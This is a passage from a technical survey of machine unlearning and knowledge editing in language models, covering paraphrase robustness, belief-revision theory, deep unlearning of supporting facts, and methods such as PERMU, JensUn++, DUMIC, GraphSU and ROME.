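PERMU starts from a question such as "What sport does Lionel Messi play?" After "He plays", the original model gives "soccer" a probability of 83% and "football" 12%. PERMU adds random noise to the tokens that most influence the output, usually those of the name. The model can then no longer tell who the question is about, and it falls back on words that merely fit the grammar, such as "the". If $x$ is the question and $x'$ its noisy version, PERMU trains the model towards

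$$p(y \mid x') - C\,p(y \mid x),$$

with $C$ set to 0.1. This lowers "soccer" and "football" together, although the forget set may list only one of them. Finding the influential tokens is slow, at 156 seconds per training step compared with 23 for a version of gradient ascent. A faster variant adds noise to the subject's name and takes 24 seconds.

On rephrased questions about the invented authors, the model gave the correct answer an average probability of 31.6% after unlearning with PERMU. The figure was 53.4% with the best competing method and 12.3% for a model never trained on these authors. The 40.73% improvement that Wang and colleagues report for implicit knowledge comes from the difference between the two methods.

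These figures are weaker evidence about rewording than they seem, because most methods had hardly forgotten the original questions either. Wang and colleagues had adjusted the learning rates so that all methods would preserve about the same amount of other knowledge. At those settings, gradient ascent still gave the correct answers about the authors an 83% probability in the original wording. On Harry Potter, it gave 68.7% in the original wording and only slightly less, 66.1%, in the rephrased one.

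Individual answers show clearer failures. After unlearning with ULD, which subtracts the scores of a helper model trained to remember the forget set, a Llama 2 model wrongly gave travelogues as the genre of the fictitious author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. It correctly answered French literature when the same question was reworded. The model treated with PERMU answered "erotica" to one wording and "mythology" to the other. Neither answer reveals the fact, but someone asking about a real author might find them more troubling than the truth.

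The ZsRE results cover the rest of the wider boundary. They come from Phi, a model with 1.3 billion weights, and each cell gives the average probability of the correct answer.

| Method | Reversed | Other name | One more step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the facts | 17.0% | 17.0% | 19.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 69.9% | 83.3% | 91.1% |
| NPO | 68.9% | 82.7% | 92.9% |
| ULD | 54.8% | 81.0% | 67.7% |
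| Instruction in the prompt | 77.9% | 48.8% | 68.3% |
| PERMU | 55.3% | 75.3% | 68.1% |

PERMU improves on gradient ascent on every type of question, but ULD matches it on reversed questions and on those that add another step. When the question uses another name, instructing the model to act as if it knew nothing about the subject works much better than either method. No method comes close to matching the model that never learned the facts. PERMU was designed to stop a model from giving the correct answer in other words, but on a small set of authors it did little better than gradient ascent. The average probability of such an answer was 9.1% after PERMU and 9.5% after gradient ascent.

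### The Challenger disaster and the Salem witch trials

Peleg and colleagues built SUITE, a set of training data and tests, to locate this kind of failure. It covers the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Google's Gemini 3 Pro extracted 25 facts about each topic, and the researchers checked them. For each fact, they wrote a direct question, a reversed question and an indirect question that appears only in the test. They then expanded each question into 10 paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the variants for training and Gemini wrote those for testing, so a method could not succeed by learning one model's style.

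A fact counts as forgotten only if none of its test questions reveals it. This is much stricter than an average, which can look good even if one wording always reveals the fact. SUITE also includes questions that the model should still answer. Some copy the form of a forget question but change the subject, such as one asking how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run the 100 metres. Others reuse a word in another sense, such as one asking the depth of Challenger Deep, the lowest point of the ocean floor.

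The paper's own method, JensUn++, trains the model to answer forget questions with "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." In about half of the training cases, the refusal starts at once. In the others, the model is given the opening words of its original answer and has to break off into the refusal. When training left out these interrupted answers, the training loss still fell almost to zero, but 48% of the Challenger facts came back under at least one question. None of the facts came back when training included them.

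In the main experiment, Peleg and colleagues removed the four topics one after another from a Llama model with 3 billion weights. The table gives the share of facts the final model still revealed and the share of its answers to forget questions that were gibberish. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with training on a retain set. PDU treats forgetting and retention as a constrained optimisation problem, and JensUn is the predecessor of JensUn++.

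| Method | Challenger, direct or indirect | Challenger, reversed | Challenger, gibberish | Salem, direct or indirect | Salem, reversed | Salem, gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 100% | 0.6% | 80% | 96% | 0.6% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 0% | 98.2% | 8% | 72% | 82.5% |
| NPO | 20% | 0% | 23.0% | 12% | 80% | 27.8% |
| PDU | 24% | 0% | 85.2% | 28% | 60% | 79.3% |
| JensUn | 12% | 16% | 83.8% | 16% | 16% | 60.5% |
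| JensUn++ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GradDiff stopped producing sentences when asked about the Challenger disaster, so it gets a perfect score if the only test is whether the answer appears. An automated judge labelled the gibberish, and it disagreed with human readers in only 4 of 278 cases. Gibberish would keep Mara's name private, but it would also show a user that someone had tampered with this part of the model's knowledge. The gibberish also spreads to other topics. When asked which friend went to India with Steve Jobs in 1974, a question unrelated to Jobs's illness, the GradDiff model repeated the word "space" over and over.

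Results on reversed questions differ greatly between the two topics. Peleg and colleagues tuned every method's settings on Challenger alone, and part of the gap may arise because these settings suit Salem less well. Reversed questions also test something slightly different from the fact, because they supply the detail and require the topic, which a model can recognise from the other words. The original model revealed 80% of the Salem facts when asked directly or indirectly but 96% in reverse, and for Steve Jobs's illness the figures were 52% and 76%. For some facts, then, it could name the topic but not supply the detail. A high score on reversed questions may therefore mean that the model can still recognise the topic, even if it has lost the particular fact.

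Translation is the least tested of the variations. Peleg and colleagues included French and Spanish questions in a set of adversarial prompts that also used role-play and other tricks. In the runs that removed the topics one at a time, this set raised the share of revealed facts by at most two percentage points for any method. The increase counts only facts that no English question had already revealed, so it doesn't show how well translation works on its own. Questions in Russian did draw supposedly forgotten knowledge out of the Harry Potter model.

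### Text derived from a book

Paraphrased questions test whether particular facts survive unlearning. Someone who wants a model to forget a whole novel may also care about text that depends on the novel without repeating its sentences. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this with 12 fantasy novels and the fan fiction based on them. They trained a Llama model on all of these texts, used NPO to unlearn one novel published after the model's original training, and applied a standard measure of forgetting to the fan fiction. The less a sentence resembled the novel in the model's internal representation, the more likely it was to count as not forgotten under that measure.

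Few forget sets have fan fiction based on them, so Jia and colleagues automated the search for related text. They train a copy of the model further on the forget set and have it rephrase each sentence repeatedly, favouring words that became more likely after the extra training. They also move each sentence away from the forget set in the model's representation. They keep only fluent sentences that the extra training made more probable, since the model can evidently learn something about them from the forget set.

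They applied this to three models, three forget sets and two unlearning methods. In 61.1% of cases, the measures of forgetting gave clearly different results on the forget set and the derived text, and usually the derived text looked less forgotten. This is good evidence that testing a model on the listed passages is a poor way to learn what it has forgotten about text less similar to them. It is weaker evidence that the original facts survived. A piece of fan fiction uses a novel's characters to tell new events, so most of its sentences don't paraphrase anything in the book. The procedure is also designed to select sentences on which the measures are likely to disagree.

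### Adding paraphrases to the forget set

If a model forgets only the wordings it was trained to forget, the obvious response is to add more wordings. Peleg and colleagues tested this on Challenger. One forget set contained only direct questions, each with 10 paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank sentences. A model trained on it with NPO revealed 16% of the facts under new wordings of the direct questions, down from 92% in the original model. But it still revealed 92% of the facts when the questions were reversed.

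They then added reversed questions to the forget set and improved the retain set. NPO now revealed nothing when asked the reversed questions, PDU's figure fell from 92% to 24%, and RMU's barely moved, from 100% to 96%. The greater variety helped most methods with the added form. JensUn++ had already reduced reversed answers to 4% without training on reversed questions, so the choice of method can matter as much as the contents of the forget set.

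RMU was unusually sensitive to surface form. After RMU training on the direct questions, the model produced gibberish for all ten harmless test questions that contained the word "Challenger" with a capital letter. One asked which American company makes the muscle car of that name, and the model correctly answered Dodge when the word was written with a small "c". It had learned to react to the capitalized spelling, even with 15 variants of every question.

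The choice of retain questions in training also matters. Peleg and colleagues paired each forget question with a retain question of the same format, so that the format gave no clue about whether to answer. When they removed the pairing, the share of Challenger facts that the model revealed under at least one question rose from 4% to 40% with GradDiff and from 36% to 72% with PDU.

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why uniform wording is harmful. They trained a model to forget the names of fictitious authors, using questions that nearly all began "What is the full name of the author born in". The answers repeated a similar phrase before giving the name. Yoon and colleagues found that gradient ascent suppressed the repeated phrase more than the name. When they later trained the model on questions of the same form about other authors,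 it recovered both the phrase and the forgotten names.

Their remedy, syntactic diversification, has GPT-4o rewrite the forget questions in varied structures before unlearning starts. They measured the similarity of two questions as

$$1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)},$$

where $d$ is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, and the denominator is the length of the longer one. The rewriting halved the average similarity between the forget questions and those used in the later training, from 0.45 to 0.22. Gradient ascent then suppressed the names about as strongly as the surrounding phrases. After 50 steps of unlearning, the later training no longer brought the names back.

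The model also forgot in fewer steps, so it was damaged less. It scored 0.31 instead of 0.16 on a combined measure of knowledge about the remaining authors, and the change took little effort. But Yoon and colleagues mainly tested whether later training restores the names, which is a different question from whether an unseen wording reveals them.

The wording a model learned from also affects unlearning. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) trained models on facts about invented people, including family relations much like Ilan's. They trained some models on a single sentence for each fact, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father," others on three paraphrases of each fact, and a third group on whole biographies in which the fact appeared among many others.

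Learning from paraphrases made the facts easier to recall in new wordings. In a Llama 2 model, the average probability of the correct answer rose from 0.47 to 0.68. Wu and colleagues found that unlearning also worked better on these facts, including on wordings that neither the training set nor the forget set had contained. Perhaps a model that has seen several wordings ties them to a common representation, so that weakening one weakens the rest. Removing a single fact from a biography while keeping the others was much harder than removing the whole biography.

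A developer who expects deletion requests could use this by paraphrasing personal facts and keeping them in separate documents when adding new training data. It probably comes too late for Ilan. If the model learned about him from a family biography, his mother's name was in the same document as his father's and sister's. Wu and colleagues also studied only facts added in further training, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to the first, much larger stage.

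No list of paraphrases can be complete. A question with four replaceable parts and five options for each already has 625 wordings, and translation adds more. The forget set doesn't need to contain them all, because methods generalise to some extent, and the best results on SUITE show that a few dozen examples can be enough to pass a demanding test. But that test covers only about 45 wordings per fact. If none of them reveals the fact, and they are a random sample of the wordings people would use, then at the 95% confidence level up to 6% of all wordings could still reveal it. At that rate, someone who tried 20 wordings at random would have about a 70% chance of finding one that works.

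A longer list would lower these figures, but paraphrasing only produces other wordings of the same question. A program that rephrases "Who is Ilan's mother?" will produce "Who is Ilan's mum?" and perhaps a French version. It cannot produce "Who is the mother of Noor's brother?" unless it has been given the fact that Noor is Ilan's sister.

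## Facts that follow from other facts

Noor is Ilan's sister, and Mara is Noor's mother. Anyone who gets these two facts from the model can work out who Ilan's mother is, even if the model no longer answers that question however it is worded. They could also work it out from who Ilan's father is and who his father's wife is. To prevent these inferences, the operator has to choose facts that Ilan never mentioned and add them to the target. Logicians have studied an idealized version of this choice, called belief revision, since the 1980s.

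### Giving up a belief

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard model in 1985, and it goes by their initials, AGM. Two of them had previously studied changes to legal codes, where repealing a rule achieves little if the remaining rules still imply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets out the model. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences $K$ that is closed under consequence, which means that $K$ already contains everything that follows from it. Contraction means giving up a belief $p$ without adopting a new one. Unless $p$ is a logical truth, the result, $K \div p$, must satisfy

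$$p \notin Cn(K \div p),$$

so what remains must not imply $p$. Forgetting a word removes part of the vocabulary, whereas contraction keeps every word and gives up a claim.

Nobody draws every conclusion from their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted $K$ as what a person is committed to believing. For a language model, the relevant closure includes whatever a user could deduce from the model's answers, because a user can combine two facts even if the model fails to.

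AGM builds the contracted set from remainders. A remainder is a subset of $K$ that doesn't imply $p$, but would if any one of the missing sentences were put back. There are usually several, so a selection function picks the ones most worth keeping, and the contraction retains only the sentences common to all the selected remainders.

Ilan's family is easier to analyze starting from a belief base, which contains only the beliefs someone holds in their own right, not those that merely follow from them. Here the base is the five facts. Suppose that a father's wife is always the mother of his children, and that a brother and sister always have the same mother. There are then four remainders, each containing two of the five facts. If the selection function picks one remainder, those two facts survive. If it picks all four, no facts about the family survive, because the remainders have none in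 common. Both results meet the requirement that what is left must not imply the target.

The choice of base also affects the result. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as separate beliefs, but Bob believes that she will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob expects her not to. Two language models could likewise give identical answers about Ilan's family but respond differently after an operator removes the same fact from each.

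### Supporting sets

In 1994, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed removing $p$ by working from the sentences that imply it. *Local Diagnosis* defines a kernel for $p$ as a subset of the base $B$ that implies $p$ and has no proper subset that does. An incision function then selects at least one sentence from each kernel for removal. For closed belief sets, *On the Link between Partial Meet, Kernel, and Infra Contraction* (2014) reports that Hansson's approach and the selection of remainders allow exactly the same contractions.

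The target fact (Ilan, mother, Mara) has three kernels. One contains only the target itself. The others are its supporting sets, the smallest groups of other facts from which someone can deduce it:

- Tomas is Ilan's father, and Mara is Tomas's wife.
- Noor is Ilan's sister, and Mara is Noor's mother.

The operator must remove the target and at least one fact from each pair, which gives four minimal choices. Logic alone doesn't determine which to choose. Gärdenfors suggested ranking beliefs by their usefulness in inquiry, so that a person gives up the least useful first and generally keeps laws of nature over single facts. An operator could instead rank facts by the model's confidence in them. Suppose its confidence is 0.9 for Ilan's father, 0.6 for Tomas's wife, 0.8 for Ilan's sister and 0.7 for Noor's mother. If the loss from removing a fact equals the model's confidence in it, the choices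 compare as follows.

| Removed along with the target | Kept | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ilan's father, Ilan's sister | Tomas's wife, Noor's mother | 1.7 |
| Ilan's father, Noor's mother | Tomas's wife, Ilan's sister | 1.6 |
| Tomas's wife, Ilan's sister | Ilan's father, Noor's mother | 1.4 |
| Tomas's wife, Noor's mother | Ilan's father, Ilan's sister | 1.3 |

The least destructive choice removes only the three facts that mention Mara. In this small example, a word list containing only "Mara" would have removed the same facts.

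These calculations depend on the two rules, which are only usually true. A father's wife can be a stepmother, and a half-sister can have a different mother. If the operator treats the rules as unreliable, neither pair strictly implies the target, and the operator has to remove only the target. The operator could also put the rules in the base, where an incision function could remove them instead of the facts. Removing the rules would preserve all the model's facts about Ilan's relatives but worsen its inferences about every other family.

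### Recovery

AGM also requires that contraction lose no more than necessary. It expresses this through the recovery postulate,

$$K \subseteq (K \div p) + p,$$

where $+$ means adding a sentence and everything that then follows. If someone gives up a belief and later regains it, all the original beliefs must return. Gärdenfors considered this reasonable, according to *Studies on Brutal Contraction and Severe Withdrawal* (2016), but it is the most disputed part of the model.

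In the standard counterexample to Recovery, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then explains that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later, the reader learns from a reliable source that she had a child. Recovery would restore the belief that she had both a son and a daughter, although the novel was the only evidence for either.

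The postulate has this effect because a closed set contains many trivial conditionals. If the set includes the belief that Mara is Tomas's wife, it also includes the belief that if Mara is Ilan's mother, then she is Tomas's wife. This conditional survives the contraction, so if unlearning satisfied recovery, a user could type the target fact into a prompt and deduce the deleted marriage. Contraction on a belief base avoids the problem because the conditional was never a separate belief in the base.

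Logicians have also tried to drop recovery while keeping closed sets. The best-known attempt, severe withdrawal, has a serious defect because it ties unrelated beliefs together. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, then for at least one of these beliefs, giving it up would force her to give up the other.

### Deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, first applied the requirement of contraction to unlearning. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the facts a model knows, $\mathcal{R}$ a set of rules, and $\Omega(\mathcal{K}, \mathcal{R})$ everything one can deduce from those facts with those rules. A method that removes the facts $U$ deeply unlearns a target $k$ if

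$$k \notin \Omega(\mathcal{K} \setminus U, \mathcal{R}).$$

If the model loses the target fact but someone can still deduce it from the facts that remain, the unlearning is superficial. A minimal deep unlearning set $U^*$ is a set of facts whose removal prevents that deduction, where keeping any one of them in the model would make the target deducible again. Ilan's target has four such sets, each with three facts.

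Wu and colleagues score a method by comparing what it removed with whichever minimal set it came closest to removing:

$$\text{Recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}.$$

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that minimal set that the model still knows. A perfect method scores 1 on both. The best-matching set can be very hard to compute, so they used a randomised procedure. It picks a fact to remove from each supporting set, repeats this for the facts that support the picked ones, and then restores any fact that didn't need to be removed. For more than half of the facts in their data, it found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets.

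The data describe 100 fictitious people, with 400 facts about family relationships and 300 about birth years, birthplaces and jobs. There are 48 rules, such as one that makes a boy the child of his father's wife. Another rule, as printed, makes a woman's husband the child of her parents, presumably a misprint. Wu and colleagues taught the facts to four models with 1.3 billion to 8 billion weights. They then made the models unlearn 55 family facts, five for each type of relationship, one at a time.

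None of the four methods reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy in any model. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 came closest, with an average accuracy of 0.77 at settings that brought recall to at least 0.8. At that accuracy, removing a single fact also removed roughly 160 others. The damage was mostly to facts closely related to the target. In the two Llama models, accuracy stayed above 0.8 for the biographical facts but was only about 0.6 for family relationships.

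The methods had a difficult task because their forget set contained only the target fact. They also had no retain set, so they could remove the right supporting facts only as a side effect. The results are good evidence that specifying a single fact is not enough, but they don't show how well the same methods would do with a better list. Even when recall is high, a user may still be able to deduce the target. If a method removed the facts about who Ilan's mother and Tomas's wife are, its recall would be two thirds, and a user could still deduce the answer through Noor.

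### Questions that chain facts together

Other tests make the fact to be forgotten one step in a longer question. Answering "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?" requires knowing that the CEO is Elon Musk and that Musk was born in Pretoria. A model that has lost the first fact should not be able to answer. Choi and colleagues used about a thousand such multi-hop questions, most of which included one unlearned fact.

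In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, NPO with further training on a retain set removed about a third of the targeted facts, as gradient ascent had done. But the success rate on multi-hop questions that depended on those facts fell only from 98.1% to 90.0%. In the smaller Phi-3.5 model, success on the unlearned facts dropped from 89.1% to 36.6%, while success on the multi-hop questions rose from 81.4% to 88.5%. The retain training probably explains the rise, since success on multi-hop questions about retained facts rose by a similar amount. Perhaps the models had learned to associate "Tesla's CEO" with Pretoria directly and could answer without the unlearned fact.

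Choi and colleagues propose a remedy, MUNCH, that operates outside the model. It splits a question into steps, has the original model answer each one, and checks how uncertain the unlearned model is about each answer. If the uncertainty is high at any step, the system refuses. The operator therefore has to keep a copy of the original model, which still contains the unwanted fact. A user can also split the question and ask for the parts that nobody asked to remove.

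Chains are only one way to combine facts. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built questions with six logical structures, including elimination, where a user rules out alternatives until one answer remains, and *modus tollens*, where the user reasons backwards from a consequence that didn't occur. When they unlearned facts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by the task-vector method, which subtracts the weight changes that come from training on those facts, accuracy fell by 63.5% on chains but by only 27.6% on *modus tollens*. With gradient ascent on the same model, accuracy fell most on *modus tollens*, by 88.6%, and least on elimination, by 33.3%. Since the hardest structure changes with the method and the model, passing a test on chains is weak evidence that a method will work on the other structures.

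### Facts the model is unsure of

Wu and colleagues' definition treats each fact as either known or unknown and each rule as certain. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) replaced both assumptions in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. They represent a model's knowledge as a confidence-aware knowledge graph, where the points are people, places and things, the links are facts, and each link is labeled with the model's confidence in that fact. Another language model, the judge, scores from 0 to 5 how well the links around a target fact support it.

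To build the graph, Wei and colleagues took candidate facts from YAGO3-10, a public database drawn largely from Wikipedia. For each one, they asked the model to choose "Yes", "No" or "Unknown", and measured the uncertainty of its choice as the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log_2 P_i,$$

where the $P_i$ are the probabilities of the three options. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it divides its probability equally between two options. A fact entered the graph if the model chose "Yes" and the entropy was at most 1. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, had instructions to use only the facts in the graph. Wei and colleagues inspected its reasoning for 50 targets and found no use of outside knowledge, and its scores correlated strongly with those of three doctoral students.

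They tested five unlearning methods on 200 facts in each of two models. In most settings, effectiveness was at least 20% lower when the judge considered the surrounding facts than when it considered the target alone. In one example, a model's answer after unlearning was very uncertain on whether B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it still affirmed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the target from these two facts, although they make it likely at best. The operator may want to block such guesses too, but no rule determines which facts count as support. With a stricter entropy cutoff, fewer facts entered the graph, and the same unlearning looked more effective.

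### Searching for supports and cutting them

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adapts this way of testing to build the forget set. Its method, DUMIC, looks for the facts that support a target in a particular model, chooses a minimal group whose removal would break every route it found to the target, and passes that group to an ordinary unlearning method. In one of the paper's examples, from the Harry Potter books, the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings follows from their having the same parents.

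The search starts at the target's subject, here Ron, and moves outwards. At each step, the program prompts the model for facts about the current person and records every name in the answer. It also uses the Jacobian lens, which translates the model's internal states into words, to find names that the model represented internally but left out of its answer. The program then prompts the model to state whether each new person has a relationship to the current one and what it is. When a chain of relationships reaches the target's object, Ginny, the program records it as a path. The search averaged 80 seconds per target in Qwen3.5-27B and 158 seconds in Gemma4-31B.

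Many of these paths are not evidence for the target fact. One might link Ron and Ginny only through a teacher they both know, for example. DUMIC therefore has a language model judge whether the facts on each path, taken together, support the target. It also uses multiple-choice questions to test whether the model reliably knows each fact, and drops any path with a fact that it doesn't. This second filter matters for unlearning because, as *Confess What You Know* found, adding facts a model never memorised to the forget set barely helps it forget the target but greatly damages the knowledge it should retain.

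The final step is a minimum cut, a standard calculation on networks. Each fact costs as much as the model's confidence in it, and the program finds the set $C$ with the lowest total cost that breaks every path from subject to object:

$$C^* = \arg\min_{C} \sum_{t \in C} c(t).$$

In Ilan's family, one path runs through Tomas and the other through Noor, and the minimum cut is the choice with a weight of 1.3. Programs can calculate such cuts quickly even in large graphs, but the calculation relies on each supporting set forming a chain. An argument by elimination, for instance, need not form a chain from the target's subject to its object.

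Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on relationships extracted from the seven Harry Potter novels. For each model, they chose as targets the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths. They then compared three forget sets: the targets alone, the targets plus every support the search found, and the targets plus only the minimum cut. For Gemma, these sets had 100, 639 and 232 entries.

Their effectiveness score gives a path 1 point if the unlearned model gets any fact on the path wrong. Otherwise, the path's score is the proportional drop in the model's confidence in its weakest fact. They average these scores over the paths for each target and then over the targets. Local utility is the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer stayed the same. The table shows the results for NPO with training on a retain set.

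| Forget set | Gemma, effectiveness | Gemma, local utility | Qwen, effectiveness | Qwen, local utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Targets and all supports | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.891 |

On Qwen, the minimum cut achieved most of the effect of removing every support and preserved far more nearby knowledge. On Gemma, it left much of the support in place. The search probably explains part of the difference. On Gemma it found 1,376 valid paths, about half as many as Wang and colleagues found by searching the graph they had built from the novels, and it would have found only 828 without the Jacobian lens. On Qwen it found 2,618, compared with 3,197 in the graph. The test used the paths from the graph, so the cut could not target those the search had missed.

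Some of the improvement came from the forget set being larger. When Wang and colleagues expanded the targets-only set for Qwen to 236 examples, the same size as the set with the minimum cut, effectiveness rose from 0.555 to 0.716. Choosing supports raised it to 0.883, so the larger size and the choice of supports each account for about half of the gain.

The effectiveness score measures damage to known paths. It doesn't include the model's answer to the target question or detect paths missing from the graph, so a model could get a perfect score of 1 and still give the answer by another route. A ruined model also scores very well. When Wang and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove all supports from Gemma, effectiveness was 1.000, but local utility and the score on a set of reasoning tasks both fell to zero.

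The method also becomes less effective as the number of targets grows. Averaged over five unlearning methods on Qwen, effectiveness was 0.99 with 50 targets, 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search covered the additional targets less well. They had ranked the targets by number of known paths, so the later ones started with fewer paths in the graph.

### Choosing supports by similarity

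In *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) chose supports without looking for deductions. They considered a company that has trained a model on its own documents and later has to remove some of them. One document might report that Acme Corp plans to buy BetaAI for $850 million, while another mentions only that Acme's largest investment this year is worth about $850 million. Under their ideal definition, a training example supports a target if a model trained without that example would be noticeably less able to reveal the target. Checking this would require retraining the model once for every example.

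Their method, GraphSU, estimates support from resemblance instead. It links two training examples more strongly if they mention the same names, relations or values, if their meanings are similar, or if learning from one would change the model in much the same way as learning from the other. The requested examples start with a quantity of "deletion pressure", which then spreads along the links:

$$r = (1-\rho)P^\top r + \rho s.$$

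Here $s$ is the starting distribution, $P$ describes how pressure moves between linked examples, and $\rho$ is the share of pressure that returns to the requested examples at each step. Examples with high scores $r$ join the forget set, but with at most about a third of the forgetting strength of the requested examples.

Khan and colleagues counted a leak whenever the model's output was close in meaning to the deleted answer. They tested a small GPT-2 model that had learned about fictitious authors, using prompts such as paraphrases and related questions. When the forget set contained only the requested examples, the model leaked 93% of whole deleted answers. With GraphSU, the rate fell to 47%. In a Llama model with 3 billion weights, GraphSU reduced the rate from 94% to 13%.

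The results were much weaker when the task was to delete one fact from an answer and keep the others, which is closer to Ilan's request. Leakage was still 82% in the GPT-2 model and 87% in the Llama model. Resemblance is a poor guide to this kind of target. The other four facts in Ilan's family all share a name with the target, so GraphSU would probably weaken all of them a little. It cannot represent that two of them reveal his mother's name only when combined.

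*UIPE* (2025) provides further evidence that removing related knowledge helps. When gradient ascent had stopped making progress, it extended the weight changes further so that they also affected related facts. The model then forgot more of the original target and became only slightly less useful in general. GraphSU may do more damage than its main measure indicates. In a version of the GPT-2 experiment that used a local model to extract facts, a score for how well GPT-2's answers matched the ones it should keep fell from 73% to 30%.

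### Harmless facts about other people

Deep unlearning removes true facts that nobody asked to remove. The smallest set of deletions that protects Ilan makes the model forget whom Tomas married and who Noor's mother is. Tomas and Noor might object, and neither fact is harmful in itself. DUMIC added 136 supporting facts to the forget set for 100 targets in Qwen. The local utility score doesn't count these as losses because it excludes every fact that supports a target.

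The facts that support an inference can also be general knowledge. Wei and colleagues point out that a model might infer that Mount Fuji is a volcano because it has a crater and volcanic activity forms craters. Removing the second premise would damage what the model knows about every other volcano. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about which connected facts to remove, and how many, since following the connections could remove much of what a model knows.

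The main reply is that stopping at the target can leave the request unfulfilled. Wu and colleagues worry that someone could extract the supporting facts from the model and deduce the target from them. If Ilan asked because a stalker is looking for his mother, a model that still names Tomas's wife has not protected her.

A more moderate reply is to keep deep unlearning but change how the operator chooses which facts to delete. Weighting facts by the model's confidence in them ignores how useful they are and whom their loss would affect. The operator could instead protect facts about other people by giving them a high weight. In Ilan's case, the best choice would then be to delete the facts that identify his father and his sister. This choice ranked worst by confidence, but all three deleted facts would have Ilan as their subject, and the model could still describe Tomas's marriage and Noor's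 parentage.

That choice is weaker against people who already know something about the family. A neighbour who knows that Tomas is Ilan's father can find Ilan's mother by asking for the name of Tomas's wife. The smallest cut would stop this neighbour, because it removes the facts that lead to Mara. To choose between the two, the operator needs to know who might be looking for Ilan's mother and what they already know. Neither the request nor the model's knowledge graph contains that information.

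## What knowledge editing shows about related facts

If changing one fact in a model also changed the facts connected with it, an operator would not need to choose supporting facts by hand. Most research on whether this happens comes from knowledge editing, which replaces a fact in a trained model with a new one instead of removing it.

### Replacing one object

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines an edit as a change of object in a fact triple, written $(s, r, o \to o^*)$, where the subject and relation stay the same. If the model had Ilan's mother as Mara when she was really Dana, the edit would be (Ilan, mother, Mara → Dana).

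One of the best-known methods is ROME, short for rank-one model editing, which *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced. It first locates the fact. Researchers swap the model's internal activations at one layer after another and measure how much the answer changes, which points to MLP layers in the early and middle part of the network. ROME then treats one matrix $W$ in such a layer as a lookup table that turns keys into values. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes the edit in three steps:

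1. Record the vector that enters $W$ at the last token of the subject's name. This is the key, $k_*$.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value, $v_*$, that makes the model answer with the new object when it takes the place of the matrix's output.
3. Add a matrix $\Delta$ to $W$ so that $(W + \Delta)k_* \approx v_*$.

The added matrix has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column and one row of numbers. A successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can make many edits at once.

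An edit of this kind changes a fact in only one direction. The ROME paper notes that a model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits.

### Six tests of an edit

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines an edit's ripple effect as the set of further triples that a model would have to add, modify or delete to describe the world after the edit. It calls the size of this set the edit's severity. Moving Rome from Italy to France is a severe edit, because it also moves the Colosseum and changes the language people speak in the city. Giving the musician Prince another sibling affects far fewer facts.

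Their benchmark, RippleEdits, uses six criteria to test facts within two steps of the edit. The examples below come from an edit that falsely makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince.

| Criterion | What the edited model should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Update facts that follow by a rule | Nicholas's sibling is Prince |
| Compositionality I | Combine the edit with facts about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Nicholas's |
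| Compositionality II | Combine the edit with facts that lead to the subject | The founder of Paisley Park Records has a sibling called Nicholas |
| Subject aliasing | Apply the edit under the subject's other names | Prince Roger Nelson has a sibling called Nicholas |
| Preservation | Keep the other correct objects | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Keep facts that don't depend on the edit | Prince's mother is the same as before |

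In the last example, Cohen and colleagues expect Prince's mother to stay the same, but one of their rules for writing test questions is that siblings have the same mother. If Nicholas has a different mother, Prince's would change under that rule.

### The results of 2023

RippleEdits has 4,000 edits built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Half concern recent facts, a quarter random facts and a quarter popular subjects. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions on average. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit.

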